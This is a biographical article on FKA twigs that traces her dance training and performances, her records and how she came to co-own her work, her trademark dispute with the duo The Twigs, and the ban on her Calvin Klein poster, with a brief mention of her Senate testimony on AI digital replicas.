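# FKA twigs: career as a dancer, musician and actor, and Senate testimony on AI likeness

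## Dance: from Cheltenham to music videos and the concert stage

FKA twigs (Tahliah Debrett Barnett, born in Cheltenham in 1988) is an English dancer, singer, songwriter, producer, director and actor. On 30 April 2024 she testified before a US Senate subcommittee on intellectual property, which was considering a draft law on computer-made copies of real people. She spoke as a performer who earns her living with her voice and body and had already developed such a copy of herself. A person's *likeness* is their recognisable face, body or voice, as distinct from their work. A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance, with or without their consent. *Deepfake* is the everyday word for a digital replica made with AI, and twigs uses it for authorised copies too.

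FKA twigs was a dancer before she released her first record, *EP1*, in 2012. The albums *LP1* (2014), *Magdalene* (2019), *Eusexua* (January 2025) and *Eusexua Afterglow* (November 2025) followed. Her first film, *Honey Boy*, came out in 2019, and she testified before the Senate in 2024.

### Training

FKA twigs told senators in her *Statement for US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property* (2024) that her mother was a dancer, and that her mother and stepfather had made sacrifices to pay for ballet, singing and acting lessons. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Why FKA twigs pole dances in Grammy-nominated ‘Cellophane’* (2020), she took ballet, tap and modern dance at 7, salsa at 8, and street dance and hip-hop from about 12. She says in the Michigan Public interview *FKA twigs is out with a new album inspired by underground raves* that she has been a professional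 since she was 12. She attended St Edward's, a private Catholic school in Cheltenham, on a scholarship and appeared in several productions there. She took opera lessons as well as ballet.

She also learned to dance outside the studio. In Broken Record's *FKA twigs*, a podcast episode recorded hours before she collected her first Grammy in 2026, she described taking the bus after school from Cheltenham to Gloucester, about twenty minutes away. She and her stepfather were the only black people in their Cheltenham neighbourhood, while Gloucester had a large Caribbean community. As a teenager she went to dancehall clubs there, where people learned set steps and then did them together.

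She started making music in the same town. In *FKA TWIGS Returns to Planet Earth*, she told the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist that at about fifteen she realised, "I didn't really love dancing. I loved dancing to the music." She began writing songs with the tutors at a Gloucester youth centre and working with MCs, in a studio where, as she remembered it, nothing really worked.

The Los Angeles Times and *Interview* report that she moved to London at 17, while 10 Magazine's *FKA Twigs Is In Her Flow State* says she arrived at 18 to enrol at the BRIT School, a state-funded performing arts school in Croydon. Her birthday is in January, in the middle of the school year, which may explain the difference. She had gone to London to become a dancer, but her attention moved to music, and she transferred to Croydon College to study fine art.

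She supported herself by working in shops and bars and at youth centres, where she helped teenagers write songs. She also taught dance. *Watch FKA twigs teaching dance lessons before she was famous*, published by Dummy, describes a video that surfaced in 2015 and shows her at 22 teaching a contemporary class at a London youth centre. She told Obrist that at about that age she lost her job because the government cut all the youth arts funding in the borough. She turned 22 in 2010, when she first appeared in other people's videos.

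### Dancing for hire

In 2010 she danced in the videos for Wretch 32's "Traktor" and Jessie J's "Do It Like a Dude". In 2011 she appeared in Jessie J's "Price Tag", Ed Sheeran's "You Need Me, I Don't Need You" and Dionne Bromfield's "Yeah Right", and in 2012 in "Time to Dance" by the French duo The Shoes. Emil Nava directed four of these six videos. The list is probably incomplete, since twigs has also named Kylie Minogue and Taio Cruz among the people she danced for, and the Irish Times profile *FKA twigs* also lists Cheryl Cole.

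A hired dancer in a pop video controls little beyond her own execution. A choreographer sets the steps, the director chooses the camera positions and the footage to keep, someone else picks the clothes, and the song is the star's. Yet the dancer's face and body remain on screen for as long as the video circulates. Twigs wears a marionette costume in the "Price Tag" video, according to the Songfacts entry on *Video Girl*.

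She was what dancers call a "choreo-head", which she explained to Obrist as someone who picks up choreography quickly but has no style of her own. Classical training had given her technique, and she liked krump, a fast and forceful street style from Los Angeles, but never quite broke through in it. The pay was also poor. "I didn't want to be a dancer," she said in a 2014 interview that Hot Press reprinted in *On this day 10 years ago* (2024), explaining that she did it because it paid better than retail.

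Cabaret gave her the creative control she lacked in video work. For about three years she sang at The Box, a nightclub in Soho, alongside contortionists from Romanian circuses. Performers there made their own costumes and invented their own characters. Hers was something between Betty Boop and Jessica Rabbit, very different from the boyish, rather awkward person she felt she was. She sang more or less the same two songs throughout. She told Obrist that this was the beginning of twigs, though she had not realised it at the time.

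"Video Girl", a single from *LP1*, draws on her hired work as a dancer in other artists' videos. "I wrote that very shortly after I stopped being a video girl," she told Pitchfork, as quoted in MTV's *Hear FKA Twigs Lie Through Her Teeth In 'Video Girl'*. She had given up dancing when she signed a record contract. Strangers still recognised her, and she would hope they had heard her music, but they would ask whether she was the girl from the Jessie J video. She always said no, and they would tell her she was lying. When Afropunk's *new music* (2014) repeated the story, that video had more than 335 million views on YouTube.

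### Dance under her own name

After FKA twigs signed to Young Turks, the London label now called Young, someone in the department that looks after artists told her, "if you dance, you're not going to be taken seriously." She partly agreed, telling the Los Angeles Times that she wanted some movement on stage but "really did not want to be known as a dancer". She made her dismissive remarks to Hot Press in this period, when she was promoting her first album and had a reason to play down her dancing. In late 2025 she wrote that "the whole of my life has been dedicated to movement", in an Instagram post that appears in Uproxx's *FKA Twigs Promises A Compelling Dance Experience*. The Hot Press remarks and the Instagram post both helped to promote new work, and how much she cared about dance at 22 probably lies somewhere between them.

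Vogueing changed twigs's mind about dancing. It grew out of the Black and Latino drag balls of New York, where dancers compete in angular, model-like poses for their "house", a kind of adopted family. In *On EUSEXUA FKA twigs Searches For The High*, Himmel writes that twigs learns a new skill for each album: vogueing for *LP1*, pole dancing and the Chinese martial art wushu for *Magdalene*. Her own account of the vogueing is less tidy. She started going to vogue nights in New York around 2012, thought it the most beautiful thing she had ever seen, and was frustrated that she could not make her body do it. She told Obrist that it eventually gave her "a freedom within my body" that she had never found as a working dancer.

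Early in 2015, four years after she had been taking instructions as a dancer herself, she directed the video for "Glass & Patron", which sets a vogue ball runway in a forest. Complex's *UNDER CONTROL* describes her sixteen hours into the winter shoot in Black Park, outside London, changing outfits, watching a monitor and giving orders by walkie-talkie. She told one dancer, "Keep a straight face for exactly five seconds, then krump."

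In February of the same year, she performed *Congregata*, a choreographed show about her life during the making of *LP1*, at the Roundhouse in London. In July, during a seven-day residency at the Manchester International Festival, she and her dancers created, performed and filmed *Soundtrack 7* at the Old Granada Studios. She directed the film, which mixes contemporary dance with street dance and came out in 2016. The Los Angeles Times calls *Soundtrack 7* the turning point, and she agreed, saying she had not been sure until then that her classical and contemporary training was still in her.

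FKA twigs took up pole dancing to make the video for "Cellophane", which she pictured straight after writing the song in 2018 as seductive but also uncomfortable to watch. She trained for about a year with Kelly Yvonne, a choreographer and pole teacher in Los Angeles, and the early sessions hurt. Andrew Thomas Huang directed the video, which came out in April 2019. In it, she walks on in towering heels before an audience that the viewer never sees, then climbs the pole and spins upside down. A flying creature with her own face comes down to meet her. She then falls into a cave, where two female figures cover her in clay. In The Fader's *The director of FKA twigs’s “Cellophane” video on the long, painful journey* (2019), Huang called it a story about "someone trying to achieve excellence". The video earned a Grammy nomination for best music video and an MTV nomination for choreography.

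For the *Magdalene* concerts she worked with Theo Adams, who founded a London performance collective, and the Canadian duo Quote Unquote Collective. They took their archetypes from commedia dell'arte, the old Italian street theatre of stock characters. She tap-danced as a jester, did contemporary and street dance in Harlequin-like costumes, and performed a pole routine to "Lights On", a song from *LP1*. At one point she swapped the microphone for a sword and did a wushu routine. She told the Los Angeles Times that she was still a beginner at wushu and wanted to show audiences her progress. In the magazine profile *FKA TWIGS*, Lordi (2020) described her as a perpetual student. She used the same training in the 2020 video for "Sad Day", where she plays a swordswoman.

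By then she described herself as a "mover" who "used to be a dancer," though she admitted to the Los Angeles Times that she could not explain the difference.

Although her label had told her that dancing would make people respect her less, FKA twigs also won recognition in concert dance. In April 2024, the month of the Senate hearing, she made her solo debut in New York with the Martha Graham Dance Company, which Graham, one of the founders of American modern dance, started in 1926. Live Nation's *FKA Twigs Announces The Body High Tour* (2025), a promotional release, credits her classical training for the invitation and calls her a guest honoree. She performed as a guest, not as a member of the company.

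That September she performed *The Eleven* at Sotheby's in London. It is a durational work, meaning that the passing of time is part of the piece, and its meditative movements are meant to ease the body into "eusexua", her word for a state of pure presence. The movements require less virtuosity than any of her earlier dance work. She also treats the piece as a method anyone can follow. A person picks an intention, such as staying off social media, and does the movements for eleven minutes in the morning to fix it in mind.

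### Body High and the camera frame

Outside choreographers worked on twigs's large-scale tours. Imre and Marne van Opstal list themselves as directors of choreography for the 2025 Eusexua Tour, with Billy Barry as their assistant. Twigs had usually started her shows slowly, but she opened these with "Perfect Stranger", the biggest dance number, in which about ten people do exactly the same steps, so any mistake shows.

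The Body High Tour ran from Miami in March 2026 to Berlin in June, with stops at Madison Square Garden and London's O2 Arena. Twigs told 10 Magazine that she was working on it with the Belgian-French choreographer Damien Jalet and with dancers who combined classical and contemporary training with specialities such as vogueing, chains and aerial pole. She had turned down pyrotechnics because she would rather spend the money on the people on stage. Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) described the tour's second date, which had a set of scaffolding and poles, six dancers who vogued and contorted and then moved as one mass, and a performer with a handheld camera whose live footage appeared in distorted colours. Thibault and Flora, who saw the Paris date on 8 June and added it to their *Pole dance, martial arts voguing* (2025), describe twigs riding across the stage on a dancer's back. James Vu Anh Pham,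 one of her choreographers, danced beside her and accompanied her on clarinet and piano. Later she brought figures from the Paris ballroom scene on stage. In October, *As FKA Twigs Is Announced As The Next Curator Of Meltdown* (Cragg, 2026) marked her appointment to choose the London festival's next programme.

FKA twigs speaks of movement as her own, but her credits list so many choreographers that she probably doesn't mean she invents every step. Her remarks about TikTok on the Broken Record podcast better explain what she means. She thinks a TikTok dance treats the dancer's head as the centre of the screen, so the body stays more or less in place and the phone's frame limits how large a movement can be. She learned hip-hop in the years of Aaliyah and Destiny's Child, in classes that nobody filmed, so she had no frame to think about. Students now commonly record the end of a class. She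 said she thought the TikTok style was good, but she didn't know how to move that way. She likes to do extreme things with her body under her own rules, such as training with a sword or learning to hang from a pole by one ankle. At 38, her rules include exercises for the spine and hips so that she can keep going for another ten years.

FKA twigs was complaining about cameras before TikTok existed. In the Obrist interview she said it was hard to learn anything new when every dance she tried on stage went straight to YouTube and got about 30,000 views. She minded people watching movements she had not finished learning, but not being on film in general, since she had directed a good deal of it herself. At the Prague raves that inspired *Eusexua*, by contrast, she found that everyone danced and no one had a phone out.

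The steps may belong to Jalet, the van Opstals or the ballroom scene as a whole. Her own contribution is the way she performs them, shaped by thirty years of classes, clubs and pole dancing. In her Senate statement she named "the way that my body moves in front of a camera" alongside her voice and her music as a reflection of who she is. Her way of moving was the first thing she was paid for, but it is harder to classify than a song or a face, because it is neither a finished work that a choreographer can take credit for nor quite an appearance that a photograph can capture.

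## Records: voice, authorship and control from EP1 to Eusexua Afterglow

Records come with credits, so it is easier to tell who made an FKA twigs song than who made one of her dances. The credits cover several jobs. A songwriter writes the words and melody, a producer chooses and shapes the sounds and often builds the whole backing track, and a performer sings or plays. The finished recording, or *master*, is separate property with its own copyright. Its owner decides where to sell it and collects the income. A label that pays for a recording usually keeps the master. Twigs has co-written and sung nearly everything she has released and produced a good part of it, but in late 2025 she still owned none of her masters.

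### From EP1 to M3LL155X

She released *EP1* herself in December 2012 on Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell directly to listeners. The EP ("extended play", longer than a single and shorter than an album) has four songs, which she made with the producer Tic. The music is slow and sparse, with breathy singing over clicks and deep bass. Discographies now list it under the label Young Turks, but Ewens says in *Free spirit*, a Rolling Stone UK profile from late 2025, that twigs signed to the label after the EP.

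*EP2* followed in September 2013. She made it with Arca, a Venezuelan producer whose beats stretch, smear and drop out. On "Water Me", twigs's voice repeats in short loops over a clock-like tick.

She told Ewens that she made *LP1* (August 2014) in her living room in Bethnal Green, east London. Paul Epworth, who co-wrote Adele's "Rolling in the Deep", worked on "Pendulum", and Arca returned as a collaborator. She recalled on Broken Record that she used to mock the four-to-the-floor beat, the steady kick drum under most dance music, and that the hi-hats on *LP1* were always changing. The album reached number 16 in the UK and number 30 in the US. It made the shortlist for the Mercury Prize, which goes to the best British or Irish album of the year, but lost to Young Fathers' *Dead*.

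The lead single was "Two Weeks". Emile Haynie, an American who had worked with Lana Del Rey, was its main producer and played the drums and most of the other instruments. Twigs co-wrote the song with him, sang it, did additional production and programmed the Tempest drum machine. It peaked at number 200 on the UK singles chart but has since passed 500,000 units in the US, counting sales and streams.

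Pitchfork's reviewer heard "silken R&B" in "Two Weeks" and compared twigs to Aaliyah and Mariah Carey. Modern R&B is vocal-led pop that descends from soul, and most of its stars are black. Twigs objected to the label. She told the Guardian in 2014 that when nobody knew what she looked like, listeners wrote that her music belonged to no genre, but that after her picture came out about six months later, she was called an R&B singer. She thought critics would have talked about the hymn-like side of her songs if she had been white. The Aaliyah comparison is fair for "Two Weeks", probably the most conventional song on the album. It suits the opening track, "Preface", much less well, because that song is built on massed, churchy voices. Her complaint was that critics used one label for both.

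*M3LL155X* (August 2015), pronounced "Melissa", is a five-song EP released with a short film. Her main collaborator was Boots, an American producer who had worked on much of Beyoncé's 2013 album. The percussion is harder and more metallic than on *LP1*, and she distorts her voice more. The record reached number 63 in the US, which is high for an EP. She then released little until 2019 besides a single in 2016 and a guest verse for the rapper ASAP Rocky.

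### "Cellophane" and *Magdalene*

Twigs recorded *Magdalene* between 2016 and 2019. When she announced it, she wrote about heartbreak and how her body had stopped working. She said she had always become good at things through practice, but this time she couldn't, so she had "no option but to tear every process down".

"Cellophane", the first single and the last song on the album, lasts under three and a half minutes. Michael Uzowuru beatboxes a soft rhythm, and Jeff Kleinman plays slow piano chords in D major. Twigs enters high and quiet, asking a partner a series of questions that begins with "Didn't I do it for you?" In the chorus she turns from the partner to the people watching, who want to see the couple apart. Her melody spans two octaves up from the F sharp below middle C, and she lets her voice crack. Partway through, the piano stops and metallic reverb takes over, with no beat until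 the drums return. Rob Moose's strings fill in behind her. The title comes from a line about feelings wrapped in cellophane, so that anyone can see them.

On earlier records, twigs often treated her voice as another electronic sound. On "Cellophane" she left it mostly unprocessed, which reviewers noted. Pitchfork named it the best song of 2019, although it never reached the main UK chart.

Twigs, Kleinman and Uzowuru wrote and produced "Cellophane" together. She didn't play the piano or the beat, and her share of the writing would be hard to separate from theirs, but the vocal performance is hers alone. The tune can still work without her voice, however. In early 2023, an impression of Miss Piggy singing the opening lines to Kermit the Frog spread across TikTok.

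The rest of *Magdalene* has many more contributors. Eight people besides twigs have full producer credits: Nicolas Jaar, Koreless, Daniel Lopatin, Jack Antonoff, Skrillex, Benny Blanco, Kleinman and Uzowuru. Four more (Noah Goldstein, Cashmere Cat, Sounwave and Kenny Beats) have credits for additional or vocal production. Their musical backgrounds vary widely. Antonoff is best known for his work with Taylor Swift, Skrillex for loud festival dance music, and Lopatin for experimental electronic records.

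Twigs has a writing credit on all nine songs and a producer's credit on seven. Jaar alone produced one of the other two, "Thousand Eyes", and Lopatin alone produced the other, "Daybed". She is the only main producer of "Home with You", with additional production from Jaar. Credits don't show how much each person did, and some of these people may have supplied just one drum sound. But she is the only person who worked on every song, and she and Goldstein were the album's executive producers.

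Although the album involved many well-known names, she finished it in a bug-infested studio because she couldn't afford a better one. She told Ewens that on the third day the wall seemed to be moving and she thought she was going insane, until Jaar walked up to it and saw the insects.

*Magdalene* reached number 21 in the UK and 54 in the US, lower than *LP1* in both countries, but most critics praised it. Metacritic, which averages reviews, gives it 88 out of 100, and Time and The A.V. Club named it the best album of 2019. Alexis Petridis had a more mixed view in the Guardian, finding some of the songs stunning and others "weirdly stifling".

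### Learning to repeat herself

Twigs's highest position in the UK singles chart is number 34, which she reached as a guest on "Ego Death", a 2020 house track by Ty Dolla $ign that also features Kanye West and Skrillex. She had rarely written her own songs for that chart, and with *Caprisongs* (January 2022) she set out to learn how chart songs work.

*Caprisongs* is a mixtape, a term musicians now use for a collection they regard as looser and less final than an album. It was her first full release with Atlantic, which put it out jointly with Young. She executive-produced it with El Guincho, a Spanish musician who had worked with Rosalía. The guests include the Weeknd, Rema, Shygirl and Jorja Smith, and several tracks use the dancehall rhythms she knew from the Gloucester clubs. The mixtape peaked at number 42 in the UK and 91 in the US.

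Twigs made *Caprisongs* quickly and, as she said on *Broken Record*, never quite finished it. Until then she had been happy to write separate melodies for the verse, pre-chorus and chorus, and to use the chorus melody only once. Now she tested whether she could tolerate a drum pattern that stayed the same for a whole song, or a bassline that simply repeated. She found that she didn't mind, and she learned to bring a melody back without feeling that someone else should be singing it. She still thinks the album's hooks are probably in the wrong order for great pop songs. In her experience, the core of a song that doesn't quite work often reappears two or three years later in one that does.

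### How she and Koreless made *Eusexua*

*Eusexua* came out in January 2025, after a leak of demos in 2023 had delayed it. It is a dance record, of a kind she would have laughed at in 2014, with techno, house, garage and a lot of late-1990s Madonna. The idea came from a rave in Prague in 2022. She had always assumed that techno wasn't for her, and on the Broken Record podcast she wondered whether being black was part of the reason. In 2014 she had complained that other people chose her genre by looking at her, and she may have ruled out techno for herself on similar grounds. When she got home from Prague, she read about house music and found that black DJs in Chicago had pioneered it.

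*Inside Track* (Tingen, 2025), a studio feature for the magazine *Sound on Sound*, gives an unusually detailed account of how twigs made *Eusexua*. It includes an interview with Koreless, whose real name is Lewis Roberts. Koreless is also signed to Young, which first brought him in to add vocal effects to *Magdalene*. He and twigs are the only people credited on every track of *Eusexua*.

Most of the songs began at writing camps in Ibiza, Big Sur and London, where twigs and Koreless invited people who would not normally meet. Twigs found one guest, Matteo Santini, on Instagram, where he was playing electronic drum machines. Three or four people improvised together, and the group came up with five or six ideas a day for a week or two. The engineer Jonny Leslie recorded it all on a central computer while the others sent him tracks from their laptops. Sometimes twigs signalled for a microphone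 before anyone had finished setting up. Her first lyrics could be gibberish with the right feeling. She and Koreless later joined the good parts of different ideas.

They aimed to leave a camp with each song about 80 per cent finished. The two of them then worked more slowly at twigs's studio, rearranging songs and changing the balance of the sounds. She programmed the Tempest, the drum machine she had used on "Two Weeks", and Koreless rates her highly on it. They called in specialists for one kind of drum or one arrangement. Sometimes they had someone else remake a whole song, then added a few pieces of the new version to the old one.

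They still felt that something was missing, and went to Los Angeles to see Marius de Vries, who has worked with Björk and Madonna. He added strings and other live-sounding parts. On "24hr Dog" he mostly removed parts, and got a co-producer credit for it. Twigs and Koreless then made rough mixes and passed the songs to the mixing engineers Manny Marroquin and Jon Castelli.

The division of labour changed from song to song. For "Girl Feels Good", the producer AOD played guitar chords, Koreless supplied a squelching acid loop, the duo Ojivolta did the drums and twigs sang over it. "24hr Dog" was an instrumental that Koreless already had, and twigs started singing as soon as he played it to her. "Room of Fools" began as a scrap of Koreless's that he and twigs spent a long time changing at her studio.

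"Drums of Death" is the track that owes most to Koreless. He had made the demo earlier and half forgotten it. In it, he cut up a recording of the South Korean rapper G-Dragon at the peaks of the sound waves. Editors normally avoid this because it makes loud pops and clicks, but he wanted the pops. He used saturation, a kind of distortion, to blend the chopped voice together, and the pops then worked as percussion. The rest of the demo was a heavily compressed drum sample. Twigs picked the track when they were looking for something "obnoxious and hard". They kept some of the G-Dragon sample and replaced much of the rest with her voice, recording every syllable 20 to 30 times to get the diction right. The writer Tintin Freeman helped with the words. Koreless is the sole credited producer, though by the end much of the material he was working with was twigs's voice.

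Koreless gave this interview to an equipment magazine, so it covers his methods more than hers. Even so, it is fair to say that he made many of the sounds and that the sound of *Eusexua* is as much his as hers. Twigs came up with many of the melodies and lyrics, sang them, programmed some of the drums, helped choose the collaborators and decided with him what to keep. This gives her a strong claim to authorship, closer to a film director's than a novelist's.

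Her label, Atlantic, also helped select the singles and coax out catchier melodies, Ewens writes, although Koreless told Tingen, "We did not try to make a hit album." Atlantic paid for her to work in Ibiza and Berlin. Before that, twigs said, she had been "a professional beggar", always scrambling for budgets.

*Eusexua* reached number 3 in the UK and number 24 in the US, her highest position in both countries. Pitchfork scored it 9.2 out of 10, and it earned her a second Mercury nomination. In February 2026 it won her first Grammy, for Best Dance/Electronic Album. On the day of the ceremony she told Broken Record that she still felt like a new artist because she had not yet had her "Let's Dance", the 1983 single that brought David Bowie a mass audience.

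### Masters, streaming and the second *Eusexua*

*Eusexua Afterglow* arrived in November 2025, ten months after *Eusexua*. Twigs made almost all of it in twelve weeks. She describes it as frivolous, and on "Sushi" she plays a star who can take a lover anywhere. The album missed the main album charts in the UK and the US.

Twigs told Broken Record that she made *Afterglow* partly so that she could leave one of her labels. She had signed to Young for a large number of records, when such deals were normal, and later agreed a crossover period in which Young and Atlantic would release *Caprisongs*, *Eusexua* and *Afterglow* together. She respected Young too much to hand over rubbish, as she knew some artists do in that position. But she had written a song, "Bluebird", that mattered to her as much as "Cellophane", and she wanted to own the master before she released it.

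She told Ewens that nobody explained masters to her when she started out, and that not owning hers had "plagued" her from the moment she understood what they were. She called the terms of her old contracts archaic and quite oppressive, though she did not blame Young and did not want to seem like a victim. Ewens reports that she will own the masters of every record she makes with Atlantic from 2026. On the podcast, she described the deal slightly differently, saying that Atlantic will give the masters back after an acceptable period. She compared it to lending a painting to a gallery for ten years and then hanging it in her living room in Hackney. If that is how the contract works, Atlantic will still control each new record during the years when it is likely to earn the most.

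When *Afterglow* came out, fans noticed that *Eusexua* had new artwork on streaming services and that four new tracks had replaced four of the old ones. Twigs had told Ewens a few weeks earlier that an idea can be perfect at the time and still develop, and that she found it frightening to leave a viewpoint on the internet forever. Ewens understood that the first version would disappear from streaming, but Twigs later told 10 Magazine that it was still there, untouched, and that nobody needed to be confused. Since she did not own the masters, her labels presumably had to agree to the change.

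She also gave 10 Magazine a financial reason. She said artists have a much better idea of how they are getting paid with vinyl, CDs and tapes, while with streaming she finds it hard to tell what a song earns or who is listening. If the platforms have no reverence for artists, she feels free to be playful with them. Her complaint about pay has some merit, because streaming services generally pay rights holders according to their share of all plays, and the label then pays the artist under their contract. A musician therefore can't work out her earnings from a play count alone, though part of that obscurity comes from the contract rather than the platform.

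She was slow to take streaming seriously. Early in her career, her manager told her that some artists were joining the new services but that she could stay off them if she liked. She casually agreed. She didn't realise until around the time of *Magdalene* that other musicians had been using the system to their advantage and she hadn't.

Twigs told 10 Magazine in early 2026 that she had been "pretty much self-managed since *Caprisongs*" and was planning her album campaign at a café behind her house. She was proud that the *Eusexua* campaign had gone her way, without her label paying influencers £5,000 to do a dance. In June 2026 she released "On Your Mind", a single with the American rapper Lil Yachty, which she said she wrote on the evening she learned she would miss Coachella and the rest of her 2025 US tour. She blamed "my previous manager and production team" for not getting the visas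 in time (Stereogum, *FKA twigs & Lil Yachty Team Up For New Single*, 2026). So she had a manager for at least part of the period, and by "pretty much self-managed" she probably means that she made the main decisions herself.

She has also been trying to depend less on other musicians. In the studio she produces by combining drum machines, pads, analogue instruments and noises, but she had never done this in front of an audience. She told Broken Record that if someone asked her to sing at a wedding the next day, she would have to ring a pianist or her band. For the Body High Tour she planned to play the machines on stage, with a musical director to help her adapt her studio methods for live performance.

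Her next large job, curating the 2027 Meltdown festival at London's Southbank Centre, involves other people's music. Patti Smith, Chaka Khan and Harry Styles have curated it before her, Cragg notes, and hers will run for eleven days. Hewitson (2026) reports in *FKA twigs has been revealed as the curator of Meltdown 2027* that the centre lets each curator freely choose the musicians, club nights and local artists, and twigs will also give a concert of her own.

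## Name, image and acting

When twigs presents Meltdown in 2027, many people will buy tickets because her name is on the programme. The public uses a performer's name to identify whose work they are getting. A picture shows her face and body, whoever took it and whatever it advertises. In a film, she uses her face and body to play a part in another person's story, and the audience knows this. Twigs has fought over her name in court, where the concern was what record buyers might believe. She has also fought with a regulator over her picture, and the regulator was concerned with what passers-by might see.

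### The name

She got the nickname Twigs from the way her joints crack, and she was using it professionally by the time she released *EP1*. In 2013 she noticed an American indie pop duo called The Twigs. Twin sisters Laura and Linda Good had performed under that name since 1994 and had registered it as a US trademark.

*Defendants' Answer, Affirmative Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2026), by the sisters' lawyers, Greenbaum, Lazaroff and Lee, quotes the correspondence that followed. On 5 June 2013 twigs emailed the sisters, said their music was "really cool" and asked whether they were happy for her to be Twigs as well. They were not, and she offered them $15,000 for an agreement that would let both acts keep their names, assuring them that she had "no intention of trying to use the name Twigs" without one. They turned the offer down and encouraged her to find something new.

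She added the letters FKA instead. Most people read them as "formerly known as", but twigs has said in several interviews that FKA "doesn't stand for anything". She wanted capitals that sounded masculine and strong, and she also considered FK1 and AFK. In 2014, however, she told a California court that she and her label had changed the name because of the sisters' objection. Both accounts could be true, since she could have needed extra letters and then picked these for their sound. Even so, she had just been told to stop calling herself Twigs, and "formerly known as" fits that situation well enough to raise doubts about her denial. The sisters' lawyers later argued that if the letters mean nothing, she was implying that she was still Twigs.

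The Good sisters sued FKA twigs on 8 April 2014, two days before her first North American concert, in Los Angeles. They asked for an emergency order to stop her using the name. The judge refused because they had not shown that money could not adequately compensate them, and because they had waited eight days after learning of the concert. They dropped the suit within a week but kept the right to sue again, and took no further action against her for ten years.

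In December 2023 twigs applied to register FKA TWIGS as a US trademark. She now has registrations in the UK, the European Union, Japan and China. According to the sisters' lawyers, an American examiner cited The Twigs in objecting to the part of the application that covered recordings, so twigs deleted that part and kept clothing, modelling and live performance. The sisters sent her warning letters in May 2024 and October 2025, and formally opposed the registration in December 2025.

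Twigs then sued them in New York on 20 March. The *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to declare that her name infringed nobody's rights. It said the Goods had demanded a seven-figure sum. It also listed other acts with similar names, including The Lemon Twigs, and compared twigs's 3.2 million monthly Spotify listeners with The Twigs' 25.

In May the sisters countersued and made this gap their main argument. The Goods alleged *reverse confusion*, in which a newcomer grows so large that the public takes the older business for the impostor. In the usual trademark case, the newcomer trades on the older name's reputation. They said that twigs had gradually begun to drop the FKA, citing among other examples the Senate hearing, where she sat behind a nameplate reading "Twigs" and did not correct a senator who called her that. They also cited messages from strangers telling them to "leave FKA twigs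 alone". These messages are weak evidence of confusion, since anyone who writes one knows that there are two acts, although some of the writers evidently thought, wrongly, that twigs came first.

The sisters' account also changed. In their 2014 suit, which twigs's lawyers quote in the *Complaint*, they gave the name on *EP2* as "FKA Twigs". In 2026 they said that she was still releasing music as "Twigs" in September 2013, when that record came out.

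On 18 August 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the sisters' claims, as Stereogum's *FKA twigs Defeats Trademark Lawsuit From Indie Band The Twigs* (2026) reports. He relied on *laches*, a doctrine that bars a claim when the person bringing it has waited unreasonably long. The Goods had known about the name since 2013 and had, he wrote, "let their claims lie fallow for at least a decade". Laches does not protect someone who infringes on purpose, but Rakoff found nothing to suggest that twigs had intended people to confuse her with the sisters.

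Twigs won because the Goods acted too late, and the ruling leaves open whether the two names are too alike. When Stereogum reported the ruling, Rakoff had not yet decided twigs's own request to stop the sisters interfering with her registration. The trademark office had suspended the sisters' opposition in April to wait for the court, according to GleanMark's case record, *The Laura Good, Linda Good Partnership (P) vs Tahliah Barnett (D)*.

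Trademark law protects a name as a sign of where goods or services come from. The test is whether buyers are likely to be mistaken about who made a record, who is giving a concert or who has endorsed either. A right over her face or voice would belong to twigs as a person and would apply even when nobody was misled. If a company released a song in a copy of her voice and stated plainly on the cover that she had nothing to do with it, buyers would know what they were getting, and trademark law would probably give her little help.

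### Directing, and the Calvin Klein poster

Twigs began directing early, which gave her more say over her image than she had as a hired dancer. In August 2014, the month *LP1* came out, she signed to Academy Films, a London production company, and posted to YouTube three videos she had directed, one starring the London dance crew Wet Wipez. Her advertisement for Google Glass, a small computer worn as glasses, followed in October.

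The short film for *M3LL155X* consists of four linked videos that twigs directed. She plays a sex doll in the "I'm Your Doll" part and appears pregnant in another, and the French fashion figure Michèle Lamy appears in a third. The doll is a literal image of a woman as an object, but twigs wrote the song, chose the image and decided how long the camera would stay on it.

FKA twigs has since both directed and performed in commercials. She directed, narrated and starred in a television advertisement for Nike, and danced in Spike Jonze's commercial for Apple's HomePod speaker. In her Senate statement, she said that she had made award-winning commercials for companies including Google and Meta, and that some were in the permanent collections of the British Film Institute and the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She was also a creative partner at On, the Swiss running-shoe company. She mentioned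 this work to show that she had always liked new technology, but it also shows how much of her income comes from brands, which pay her for her visual judgment as well as for appearing in their advertisements.

In April 2023 Calvin Klein, which was paying twigs as a model, put up a poster in Britain that showed her with a denim shirt half on and nothing underneath. The side of one breast and the side of her bottom were visible, and the text read "Calvins or nothing". Two other posters in the campaign showed the model Kendall Jenner, topless with her arms across her chest in one and pulling jeans on or off in the other. Two people complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising.

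In January 2024 the ASA banned the poster of twigs and cleared both posters of Jenner. It found the picture of twigs offensive and irresponsible because it presented her as a "stereotypical sexual object", a finding Conventus Law quotes. It also found the picture too sexual for a street poster, which anyone might walk past.

Twigs replied on Instagram that she saw a strong woman of colour whose body had come through a lot of pain, not the object the ASA described (Watson, 2024, *'Not afraid to change decisions'*). Having looked at similar campaigns, she wrote, "I can't help but feel there are some double standards here" (afaqs!). Many people thought the same, because Calvin Klein had just released pictures of the actor Jeremy Allen White in his underwear. She also said she wanted to meet the standard of Josephine Baker, Eartha Kitt and Grace Jones (Waite, 2024, *The decision to ban FKA twigs'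 Calvin Klein ad has been overturned*).

In March the ASA replaced its ruling on the twigs poster, withdrawing the finding that it objectified her but keeping the ban. It now thought that she looked "confident and in control" and that the picture, though sexual, was not explicit. But it still found that her "seductive gaze, pouting lips" and the position of the shirt together made the poster "overtly sexual" and unsuitable for a place where children would see it. The regulator wrote that Jenner also had a seductive expression, but that her jeans and arms covered more of her. It called one picture of Jenner mildly sexual and the other suggestive enough to keep 100 metres away from schools.

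In its *Revised Calvin Klein ruling*, the ASA said that the criticism had given it pause, but that it reopened the case because it had come to think its wording treated the three posters inconsistently. The regulator denied that race had played any part, and it thought the Jeremy Allen White pictures would probably not have broken its rules either. The denial is hard to test because the decision rests on impressions, such as the look in a model's eyes, that reasonable people will read differently.

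Calvin Klein had told the ASA that twigs helped to produce the picture and approved it before publication, and had submitted interviews in which she described feeling empowered. But the ASA judged the poster by how it would appear to people in the street, who would not know she had agreed to it. The ban changed very little, because the posters had already come down in the normal rotation. The withdrawn finding probably mattered more to twigs, since a public body had described her as an object in a picture she had approved.

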